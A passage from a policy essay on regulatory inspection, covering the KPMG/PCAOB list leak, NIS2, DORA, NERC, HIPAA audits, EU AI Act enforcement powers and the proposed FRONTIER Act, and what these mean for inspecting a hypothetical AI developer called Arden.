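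The board then inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks for the 2016 cycle and found deficiencies in the work on loan losses in six of them. This comparison is valuable because field experiments on inspection have not tested the effect of notice directly. It is also rough, because the numbers are small and the inspectors had good reason to look harder the second time. Even so, the change from no criticisms to six in ten is difficult to explain without the leak.

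### Penalties and overturned convictions

KPMG paid $50 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered KPMG auditors' sharing of answers to training exams. The SEC barred Sweet from practising before it as an accountant, and barred Whittle in 2021.

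Prosecutors also charged six people. Four pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019. All six convictions were later thrown out. Wire fraud requires taking money or property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a regulator's confidential plans are not property. Prosecutors conceded that the inspection lists had value only for regulating. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that judges vacated all four guilty pleas and let the government drop its cases against Middendorf and Wada. By then Holder had served eight months in prison.

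A legislature that sets up inspections of AI developers should probably make leaking or using a selection list a specific offence, so that prosecutors don't have to stretch a general fraud law to cover it.

### Why the list needed guarding

Suppose an accounting firm has 500 listed clients and inspectors will review 50 of its audits. If nobody at the firm knows which 50, every audit team faces some chance of inspection, 10% on average, and has a reason to work carefully. Once the firm has the list, it can put its best people on those 50 audits and neglect the other 450. In the deterrence formula, *p* falls to zero for the 450, while *d* falls for the 50 because the firm has cleaned up the evidence. The regulator makes as many visits as before and sees better results, so it may conclude that inspection is working.

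Random selection wouldn't have stopped Wada from reading out the names, since a leaked random list is as useful as any other. The board's mistake was to draw up a list while KPMG could still change the files, and to leave it within reach of staff who didn't need it. One remedy is to restrict the list to the people running the inspection and limit how soon they can take jobs with the firm they inspect. The other is to lock the evidence before anyone draws up the list, which protects the inspection even if the list leaks. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of signing, and in 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that cuts the general limit from 45 days to 14.

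For Arden, this would mean that inspectors choose which test results and computing logs to examine only after the company has locked them. This protection doesn't cover unfinished work, as the list for 2017 shows. The audits on it had no final files to lock, so only secrecy could have kept the firm from favouring those audits. An inspectorate that wants to see how Arden handles a training run still in progress would also depend on secrecy.

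### Whether inspections improve audits

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it, such as whether auditors report unwelcome news. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because their governments refused to allow it. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The study grouped auditors by whether they could be inspected, so its results include the effect of the threat of inspection as well as of inspections themselves. But countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways that affect audits.

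DeFond and Lennox (2017) avoided that problem in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* by following the same American firms over time. When inspectors reported more faults in a firm's audits of its clients' financial controls, the firm then gave more clients a failing opinion on those controls. The additional failing opinions went to clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors, which suggests that the opinions were deserved. Audit fees also rose. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 law, and that they had been worse on average than those who stayed. Part of the benefit of inspection may therefore come from firms leaving the market to avoid it.

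Investors and companies also seem to value inspection. Aobdia and Shroff (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share*, found that foreign accounting firms gained 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published reports on them, compared with competitors it had not inspected. Shroff (2020) found that companies raised more outside money and invested more after their auditors were inspected. These results show that people trusted the accounts more, but they don't establish that the accounts were better.

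Auditors often object that inspections make them write more down without making them check more. Aobdia (2018), using confidential PCAOB data, found that firms put more effort into an audit after inspectors had criticised it, but the extra hours could have gone into testing or into paperwork. The KPMG case partly supports the objection. The firm reworked the bank files after signing its opinions, when it should already have gathered all the evidence behind them. The changes came too late to make those opinions any sounder, yet the inspectors praised two of the files.

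The findings on failing opinions are the best answer to this, because an auditor can't produce a justified criticism of a client by tidying a file. Inspection probably improves audits, though by less than the improvement in inspection results suggests.

### Access to auditors in China and Hong Kong

The PCAOB also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and has done so in more than 50 other jurisdictions. For years China was the most important exception. Chinese companies raised money from American investors, but the Chinese government treated audit papers as possible state secrets and restricted their transfer abroad. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC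 to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

The board demanded to choose the firms and audits itself without consulting the Chinese authorities, to see complete, unredacted work papers, and to interview and take testimony from anyone involved in an audit. Otherwise, the authorities could have selected the audits with the fewest problems, or removed passages from the papers without inspectors knowing what was missing. Without interviews, inspectors couldn't have asked anyone to explain the gaps.

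Beijing agreed to the terms in August 2022, with a special procedure that let inspectors view some sensitive personal data but not take it away. Before accepting the agreement, the PCAOB tested it by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to review eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board declared that it had obtained full access, which lifted the threat of delisting. The following year it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

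More than a decade of negotiation had not secured this access, but a deadline backed by a severe penalty did so in under two years. A government that wants to inspect a foreign AI developer could likewise make access to its market conditional on inspection, provided the developer needs that market.

The agreement with China needs continuing attention. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai while Washington was scrutinizing the arrangement more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Accountants outside China have also challenged the board's power over staff abroad. *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* (Perera, 2026) reports that three accountants from Southeast Asia sued the board in November for requiring them to fly to Washington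 at their own expense or face sanctions.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The board has less money and a different approach from a few years ago. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the measure failed in the Senate. Its 2026 budget is 9.4% lower than its 2025 budget. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) counted 39 enforcement actions against auditors by the PCAOB and the SEC in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Most of the PCAOB's actions came before its chair resigned in July. Logothetis took over in January 2026 after four decades at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest firms the board inspects. His career there gives him close knowledge of auditing and raises the usual worry about regulatory capture.

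Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, describes a staff report that found better inspection results across a broad range of audit firms inspected in 2025. The regulator produced these figures itself from a sample chosen mainly by risk, so part of the improvement could come from which audits inspectors picked or how strictly they judged them. KPMG's results also improved in 2016, after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits to be inspected.

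Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control. On 2 November the SEC approved amendments to the rule behind this plan, QC 1000, which requires firms to design such a system and report on it to the board each year, as Vien explains in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. A good argument for the change is that reviewing 50 files can't repair hundreds of audits, whereas better training or a different way of paying partners might improve all of them.

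A firm's quality control system can look sound in its documentation while its audits are poor, and inspectors discover this by opening files the firm did not expect them to open. At KPMG, the people who obtained the inspection lists and had the files reworked were in charge of quality control.

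## How cybersecurity regulators inspect

Cybersecurity regulators have to judge computer networks that can change several times a day, unlike an audit file, which stays the same once the firm has locked it. They often have to do this at thousands of companies. Their laws combine on-demand, random and suspicion-triggered inspection in different ways.

### Two triggers in one European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called NIS2, sets security duties for organisations that society depends on. Each member state writes these duties into its own law, and national authorities inspect the organisations.

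NIS2 divides organisations into essential and important entities. Essential entities are mostly large firms, with roughly 250 staff or more, in the most critical sectors, such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. Important entities are mostly medium-sized firms in those sectors, and medium-sized and large firms in sectors such as food, chemicals and postal services. There are exceptions because size is only a rough guide to how much damage a failure would do. Central government bodies and internet domain registries are essential whatever their size, and a country can add a small firm that is the only provider of a vital service. AI development is not a listed sector.

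| | Essential entities (Article 32) | Important entities (Article 33) |
|---|---|---|
| **When officials may act** | At any time, including at random | When they have "evidence, indication or information" of a breach |
| **What they may do** | Inspect on site, make "random checks", run regular, targeted or ad hoc audits, scan systems, demand data | Inspect on site, run targeted audits, scan systems, demand data |
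| **Maximum fine (countries may set it higher)** | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **If the firm ignores orders** | Suspend its certification, or seek a temporary ban on its chief executive | No equivalent |

Suppose an electricity distributor called Eastmere, with 900 staff, gives a contractor remote access to its control systems on 10 January and protects the account with only a password. In May the authority picks Eastmere for a random check. The inspectors ask for a list of remote accounts, watch an engineer log in to several of them, and find that the contractor's account has no second login step. The account has been exposed for about four months, but nobody has used it to break in. The inspectors send Eastmere their preliminary findings, give it time to respond, and then order it to fix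 the account by a deadline. If the danger were immediate, they could issue the order without waiting for a response.

Suppose a food manufacturer called Pellworth, with 120 staff, makes the same mistake on the same day. Pellworth is only an important entity, so Article 33 does not provide for a random check in May. In September criminals use the account to copy payroll records, and a newspaper reports that the records are for sale. That report gives the authority grounds to send inspectors with nearly the same powers as at Eastmere, but they arrive after the theft.

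The authority could have acted sooner on quite weak evidence. The preamble to NIS2 lists tips from citizens, companies, other authorities and the media as possible grounds for action, and leaves authorities to judge whether a tip suggests a breach of the directive. A contractor's complaint about the password in March would probably have been enough. National incident-response teams may also scan the public-facing systems of both classes without breaking in, which could reveal a poorly protected login page.

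Under the preamble, important entities also don't have to document their compliance systematically, and authorities have no general duty to supervise them. This saves both sides money, but inspectors will find fewer records. Pellworth, with a turnover of €30 million, could face a fine of almost a quarter of its annual sales. Combining high fines with few inspections resembles Becker's advice and shares its weakness, because Pellworth may ignore even a ruinous fine if it expects no inspection.

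Article 32 requires that authorities have the power to make random checks, but NIS2 sets no minimum number, and countries may let authorities put the riskiest cases first. An understaffed authority could go for years without visiting Eastmere. The theory of inspection suggests that random checks deter best when the inspector has committed to a rate, and a country would have to add that commitment itself.

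EU member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most were late. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, so by late 2026 its authorities had held the new powers for less than a year. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes in *Supervision of entities in scope* that the details of supervision depend on national legislation, so practice will also vary between countries.

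Britain, which has left the EU, still relies on regulations from 2018. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would update them. Compliance Hub, a website for compliance staff, reported that the bill had passed the House of Commons and would enter committee stage in the House of Lords on 1 September 2026. The site expected the bill to become law in late 2026 but to have little practical effect until about 2028, because ministers still have to write the detailed rules.

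### Technology suppliers to finance

Many banks now run on other companies' computers, so an examiner inside the bank can see only part of the risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial authorities oversee the suppliers that banks and insurers depend on most. In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

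One of the EU's three financial supervisory bodies leads oversight of each supplier. It can request information, open an investigation in which it examines records and summons representatives to explain them, or inspect the supplier's premises and seal records there. It doesn't need to suspect a breach to do any of these. It normally gives reasonable notice of an inspection, but can skip this in an emergency or if notice would make the inspection useless.

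A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company the size of Arden, with an annual turnover of €40 billion, that is about €1.1 million a day, or €200 million in total. If an inspection might expose Arden to the maximum fine of €1.2 billion in the earlier example, refusing inspectors could cost it less than admitting them. A law on AI developers would need a penalty for refusal at least as large as the penalty for whatever an inspection might find.

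DORA partly avoids this problem because its inspections lead to recommendations instead of fines. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of the supplier. Losing customers is a serious threat to a cloud company, but it would do little to stop an AI developer from using a model internally.

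The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities don't object. An EU inspectorate seeking to visit an American AI developer's offices could face the same restriction.

### Audits, spot checks and confessions on the power grid

The regulator of North America's electricity grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), uses all three triggers. NERC sets security standards that are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada, and six regional bodies do most of the checking. They audit the companies with the largest role in running the grid at least every three years, usually with about 90 days' notice. Between audits they can make spot checks at random, after an incident, or to verify something a company has told them. They can also open an investigation after a complaint or a disturbance on the grid.

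Much of the system depends on companies reporting their own violations. A utility that discovers it forgot to remove a former employee's access can expect more lenient treatment if it reports and fixes the mistake than if an auditor finds the account. A spot check can then confirm that the access has been removed. Companies find and report most of the recorded violations themselves, as the theory would predict if they expect auditors to find what they hide. But companies may also be more willing to report small paperwork faults than serious ones, and the number of reports isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

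Self-reporting hasn't kept every company compliant. In 2019 NERC fined a utility $10 million for 127 violations, some of them long-running. It withheld the utility's name to avoid helping attackers.

### Health-data audits that tested very little

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires US hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect patients' electronic records. Since 2009, US law has also required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to audit these organisations periodically, which it does through its Office for Civil Rights (OCR). OCR's audit programme had the legal authority to inspect routinely and without suspicion, but it shows how little such a programme can achieve without money or follow-up.

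OCR ran a pilot with 115 organisations in 2011 and 2012, then audited 207 in 2016 and 2017. The second round consisted entirely of desk audits, in which staff review documents without visiting. OCR had also planned a smaller number of full on-site audits but never carried them out.

*The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that OCR's desk audits tested at most eight of the 180 requirements in its published audit guide. Only two came from the security rules. They were risk analysis, in which an organisation works out how someone might steal or damage its data, and risk management, in which it acts on what it finds. None of the eight covered physical or technical safeguards, so an auditor might read a hospital's plan for controlling access to records without checking whether a former nurse could still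 log in.

HHS (2020) reported that OCR had chosen those two requirements because organisations had struggled with them in the pilot, and that most organisations failed them again. OCR did not require organisations to fix the problems the audits found. It identified more than 70 organisations with serious problems but opened follow-up reviews in only three cases.

OCR responded that it had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance, and that requiring organisations to correct faults might discourage them from taking part. It also argued that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of correcting a fault. The HHS Office of Inspector General rejected that argument because an organisation that pays must still obey the rules. A duty to correct faults could indeed reduce participation in a voluntary programme, which is a good reason to make inspection compulsory.

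HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* states that OCR started no new audits in 2024 because it lacked the money. But HHS's web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*, last reviewed on 31 December 2024, announced that audits of 50 organisations had begun.

This left OCR relying almost entirely on suspicion to trigger inspections. Of the 730 compliance reviews it opened in 2024, 663 (91%) followed a reported breach affecting at least 500 people. Organisations took corrective action in 84% of the 797 reviews OCR closed that year, but only 13 reviews ended in a settlement with a payment and a corrective action plan.

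The reviews can also be slow. In October 2017 OCR began examining Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system, after media reports of a security incident. It found, among other failings, that Heritage Valley had not done a proper risk analysis. OCR settled the case for $950,000 in February 2024, more than six years after the review began. In April 2026 it announced four more settlements over ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The four breaches affected more than 427,000 people, according to the law firm Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026).

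HHS proposed stricter security rules in January 2025, including a requirement for multi-factor authentication, the second login step that Eastmere's contractor lacked. The department had still not finalized the rules in late 2026, and National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* gave July 2027 as the forecast date for the final rules.

### Whether these inspections prevent breaches

There is very little evidence on whether OCR's audits improved security. OCR could have compared the organisations it audited with similar ones it did not audit, but it never defined a measure of improvement. The inspector general concluded that OCR's oversight of the programme was not effective at improving cybersecurity. The inspector general based this on the lack of follow-up and measures, and on a reading of 30 audit reports, all on hospitals and health systems, rather than on a comparison of breach rates.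 OCR later prepared a 41-question survey that asked audited organisations, among other things, whether the audit had helped. The survey is voluntary and asks about an audit seven years earlier, so the answers won't settle whether the audits improved security.

Breach counts are weak evidence of whether audits work. Reports of breaches affecting 500 or more people rose by 87% between 2016 and 2022, but 207 narrow audits could hardly have changed the national total, and criminals were also getting better at extortion. An organisation that improves its monitoring may even report more breaches, because it notices intrusions it would once have missed. The effect of inspections on the power grid is also hard to measure, because by the mid-2020s nobody had publicly attributed a North American blackout to a cyberattack.

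The field experiments on factories and pollution suggest that inspection has some effect, but security differs from workplace safety because attackers look for the weaknesses that inspectors missed. Fixing nine out of ten weaknesses might prevent most accidents but still leave a determined intruder a way in. A regulator that checks 8 out of 180 requirements may therefore get much less than 8/180 of the benefit of checking them all.

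### Why a check of software ages quickly

Suppose inspectors find Eastmere fully compliant on 1 March. Its staff and suppliers make 20 changes a day to its systems, and each change has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a required safeguard without anyone noticing. The chance that every safeguard still works is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%, after 30 days and about 17% after 90 days. These numbers are invented, but inspectors who checked such a system once a year would learn little about its condition for most of the year.

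A firm can exploit the same speed. Eastmere could switch on the second login step the morning the inspectors arrive and switch it off when they leave.

One remedy is to examine a period instead of a moment. When accountants report on a technology company's security controls, a "Type I" report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a "Type II" report covers whether they worked over several months. NERC's standards apply the same idea to utilities, which must review new security patches for their more important systems at least every 35 days. An auditor who arrives after three years can therefore ask for the records of about 31 reviews and will see if one is missing, even if every system is up to date that day.

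But this works only if the records still exist. NERC's standards require utilities to keep many security logs for just 90 days, about 8% of a three-year audit cycle. For the rest of the cycle, the auditor has to rely on evidence that someone reviewed the logs at the time.

A system's administrators can often delete its logs, and so can an intruder who takes over an administrator's account. A firm can guard against this by immediately copying each entry to a separate system that those administrators can't change. It can also chain the entries together. Software computes a short fingerprint of each entry combined with the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If a regulator already holds last week's fingerprint, it can detect any change to earlier entries.

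Neither method can reveal an event that the system never recorded. In its breach investigations in 2024, HHS found that health organisations needed to improve their audit controls, which record activity on a system, and their reviews of those records. Inspectors who arrive after a breach at such an organisation may not be able to tell what happened.

An AI developer can change its systems just as fast. Suppose inspectors test Arden's internal model on Monday, when it can only suggest changes to code. On Tuesday an engineer gives it permission to start training runs, which takes a few minutes. The inspectors' report is accurate for Monday but doesn't include the new permission. To find out about it, officials would need either a continuous feed of data from Arden or a later visit and a log of permissions that Arden's staff can't rewrite.

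## What governments may demand of AI developers by law

The European Union probably has the widest legal powers to inspect AI developers, but the most intrusive ones cover AI products, not the underlying models. American officials can compel documents under general laws, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would send private verifiers into the largest developers.

### The European Union's powers over models

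The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and AI systems, such as the chatbot itself. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on companies that provide models. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

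The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover requests for information (Article 91), evaluations of models (Article 92), corrective measures (Article 93) and fines (Article 101). The official text is on the Commission's website. Suppose Arden sells models in the EU and falls under the systemic-risk rules.

**Dialogue.** The AI Office normally begins with informal talks, which it has held with developers since 2025. In a public answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls them "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if they are not enough. The Act also allows, but doesn't require, the Office to open a "structured dialogue" before it demands information, access or corrective measures. In a dialogue, Arden chooses what to show, much as it does in voluntary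 testing.

**Requests for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. It can do this on demand, without suspecting a breach. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office sent its first such requests on 29 August 2026, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

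The wording of a request would determine whether it exposed Arden's missing sabotage test. If the Commission asked for the results of every test named in Arden's safety policy, Arden would have to admit that it had only three or give a false answer. If the Commission asked for the evaluation report on a model already on sale, Arden could answer truthfully without mentioning the test.

**Evaluations.** Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can do this to assess the provider's compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, but it can do it to investigate systemic risks without first requesting documents.

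Under the second ground, the AI Office may investigate risks "in particular" after an alert from the EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The phrase "in particular" means that the Office may also investigate without an alert. The panel can use an alert under Article 90 to warn of a concrete risk or to suggest that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. It can also ask the Commission to send a request for information on its behalf, but the Commission may decline.

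Article 89 also gives companies that build products on someone else's model the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. According to the Mondaq briefing, a well-supported complaint can give the Office a factual basis for an inquiry.

### What an evaluation can reach

Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an application programming interface (API), the channel that ordinary software uses to query a model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can also ask for a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. It can ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

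For Arden, this could include the helpful-only version that staff use in-house, which the Commission could not reach through a public API.

The Commission can also make a provider stop logging what the evaluators do. If Arden could read the evaluators' questions, it could train the next version of its model to do well on them, much as KPMG prepared the audit files it knew inspectors would open. The regulation limits this power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. That limit is sensible because, without logs, an evaluator with deep access could damage or copy a model undetected.

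The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, from an open call, a standing list or the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and funding, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but doesn't choose one, which avoids the main fault of Gujarat's old audit system, where polluting plants hired their own auditors. The independence criteria could leave the Commission short of experts, since many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that build them, but recent contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert.

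The Commission must notify a provider before an evaluation by sending it a decision that gives reasons, describes the access the Commission wants and sets a time limit. The regulation sets no minimum for that limit, so it could be short, but Arden might still have time to run the missing test before the evaluation.

The regulation also provides for information that a developer shares in real or near-real time. Officials could use such a feed to see a change to Arden's internal model on the day it happened. But the regulation lets the Commission set only the method and duration of the sharing. The duty to share would have to come from the AI Act itself, and a provider might dispute whether a request for information can oblige it to keep answering for months.

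### No right to enter a model provider's offices

None of these provisions lets the AI Office enter a model provider's premises or question its staff. Articles 91 to 93 cover documents, information, access to the model and corrective measures, and the implementing regulation does not add entry or interviews. In July 2026 lawmakers added both powers to the rules on AI systems but not to those on models, so it's hard to argue that the model rules include them implicitly. Evaluators who need access to the hosting infrastructure might have to work in a data centre, but only to examine the model.

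The Commission can still send Arden written questions. Arden decides who drafts the reply, and Article 91 allows its lawyers to send it. The company remains responsible for any false statement, but the head of research who postponed the test in a corridor conversation would never have to speak to an official. If Matteucci and colleagues are right that inspection depends on speaking directly to the people responsible for a system, this is the most serious gap in the EU's powers over models.

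### Corrective measures and fines

The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A provider could therefore prevent such an order by blocking the evaluation. The Commission could still fine it for refusing access, or take the much blunter step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. If a provider offers during a dialogue to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

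In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before formal proceedings begin. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement. The Commission can then keep a model off the market while it investigates.

A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, answers one misleadingly or refuses access to a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a technology supplier under DORA, Arden would therefore risk as large a fine, up to €1.2 billion, by refusing to cooperate as by revealing a violation.

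Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It must impose the fine within five years of the infringement, or of the date the infringement ended if it was continuing. Each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

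The long period helps deterrence. If Arden faced only a 10% chance of inspection each year, its chance of at least one inspection in five years would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That is almost the 42% needed to deter it in the earlier example, provided the evidence survives and Arden minds a fine in 2031 as much as one today. A fine five years later would not help anyone the untested model had harmed in the meantime.

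### The weak point is internal use

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. Arden could argue that the Commission has no power to ask about its new model until the model reaches customers.

The Commission could argue that using a model to write production code every day is more than prototyping. A developer also has to notify the Commission once it knows that it is building one of the most advanced models, so officials would at least know that the model existed. They could then ask about its early use when they assessed it after release. But an EU court would have to settle whether such use goes beyond prototyping, and a developer that never released its best model might escape the question altogether. The corrective measures have a similar limit, because restricting,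 withdrawing or recalling a model keeps it from customers, and nothing in Article 93 expressly lets the Commission order a company to stop using its own model internally.

### Stronger powers over AI systems

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Office now supervises AI systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, as well as AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts, some other high-risk systems, and those that financial institutions use.

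The AI Office has the powers of a conventional inspectorate over these systems. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law, which Commission officials have long used to raid companies they suspect of fixing prices. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* reproduces the adopted article.

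Suppose Arden sells a coding assistant built on its own model and has an office in Dublin. The AI Office first informs the Irish authority. AI Office officials can then visit Arden's office unannounced, under a power that Article 75a takes from EU product-safety law. They tell Arden the subject and purpose of the visit, the possible fines and its right to go to court. They may read and copy records in any form, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or files while the inspection lasts. If Arden obstructs them, the Irish authority must help them and can call the police.

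The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach before it opens a formal investigation. But it may use its inspection powers before then, on its own initiative or after a complaint, so the inspections are on-demand. In countries where entry requires a court's permission, the judge may ask what grounds the Office has for suspicion and whether the visit is excessive, but not whether it is necessary. An inspection without any suspicion could therefore be harder to carry out in those countries.

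Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power for models.

Under *Article 75c*, the AI Office can charge a company that refuses an inspection up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, five times the rate in DORA. For Arden, that is about €5.5 million a day, and the total would exceed the maximum fine of €1.2 billion after about seven months. But the maximum fine for sending the Office a misleading reply is oddly low, at 1% of turnover, compared with 3% for ignoring a binding decision. For models, the maximum is 3% for both.

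The AI Office could learn something about Arden's models by inspecting its coding assistant. It may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, including enforcing the rules on models. But the inspection must concern the AI system, and officials can enter only premises in the EU. If Arden trains its models in California, its Dublin office may hold little besides sales contracts. The AI Office may also inspect remotely, which would partly overcome the restriction to EU premises if Arden cooperates.

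The two regimes are poorly matched. Officials can question a chatbot's engineers without warning, but must ask in writing about the far more dangerous model inside it. Being unable to enter premises matters less if inspectors can do most of their work remotely, but remote work is no reason to rule out interviews, since they can also take place by video.

### What American officials can compel now

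No federal statute gives American officials a right to inspect frontier AI developers as such. President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but these reviews are voluntary, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call in June 2026.

Officials have general powers over companies that also cover AI developers. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can order a company to file a written report on its business without suspecting wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study AI investments and partnerships, and it published a staff report a year later. At that pace, the orders can help the agency study an industry but would rarely reveal a problem in time to stop it.

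When the FTC investigates possible deception, it can also demand documents and sworn testimony from particular people. It could investigate Arden's published promise to run four tests, since a company that breaks a public promise about its product may be deceiving its customers. The FTC would first need some reason to look into the promise, and it would have to go to court if Arden refused to answer.

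Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject Congress might legislate on. They can question Arden's head of research in public, which the European Commission can't do. But a committee acts when its majority wants to, often after a scandal, and has no staff to test a model. None of these powers gives officials hands-on access to a model or requires them to carry out regular inspections.

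### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a national system in which private organisations inspect AI developers. According to LegiScan, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees the same day.

The duties grow with the size of the company. A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the bill, "large" developers also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. "Very large" developers have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argued in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that this approach targets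 only a handful of companies and spares smaller ones needless red tape.

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor could see all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, though the developer could insist that the auditor read records on site and take no copies. As a commentary in Policy Gradients points out, the audit checks only whether the developer follows its own framework. An auditor would notice if Arden had run three tests instead of the four in its framework, but would have no duty to decide whether four were enough.

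For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" would have to judge whether the safety measures are adequate, including for internal use. It would monitor the developer continuously and report at least every six months. Each report would go to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. If Arden's verifier reported in January and July, the government might learn of the test skipped in March about four months later, roughly when the engineer's letter arrived in the earlier example. The government could learn sooner, because a verifier would have to report within seven days of finding that its last favourable assessment no longer holds.

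Officials could ask for a verifier's full report and its supporting materials at any time. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check on repairs or follow a significant change in risk. The Under Secretary could use the power to reproduce findings for random rechecks like those that kept assigned auditors more honest in Gujarat. But no clause lets officials enter a developer's premises, interview its staff or test its models, so, like the PCAOB's inspectors, they would see only what the private checker had kept.

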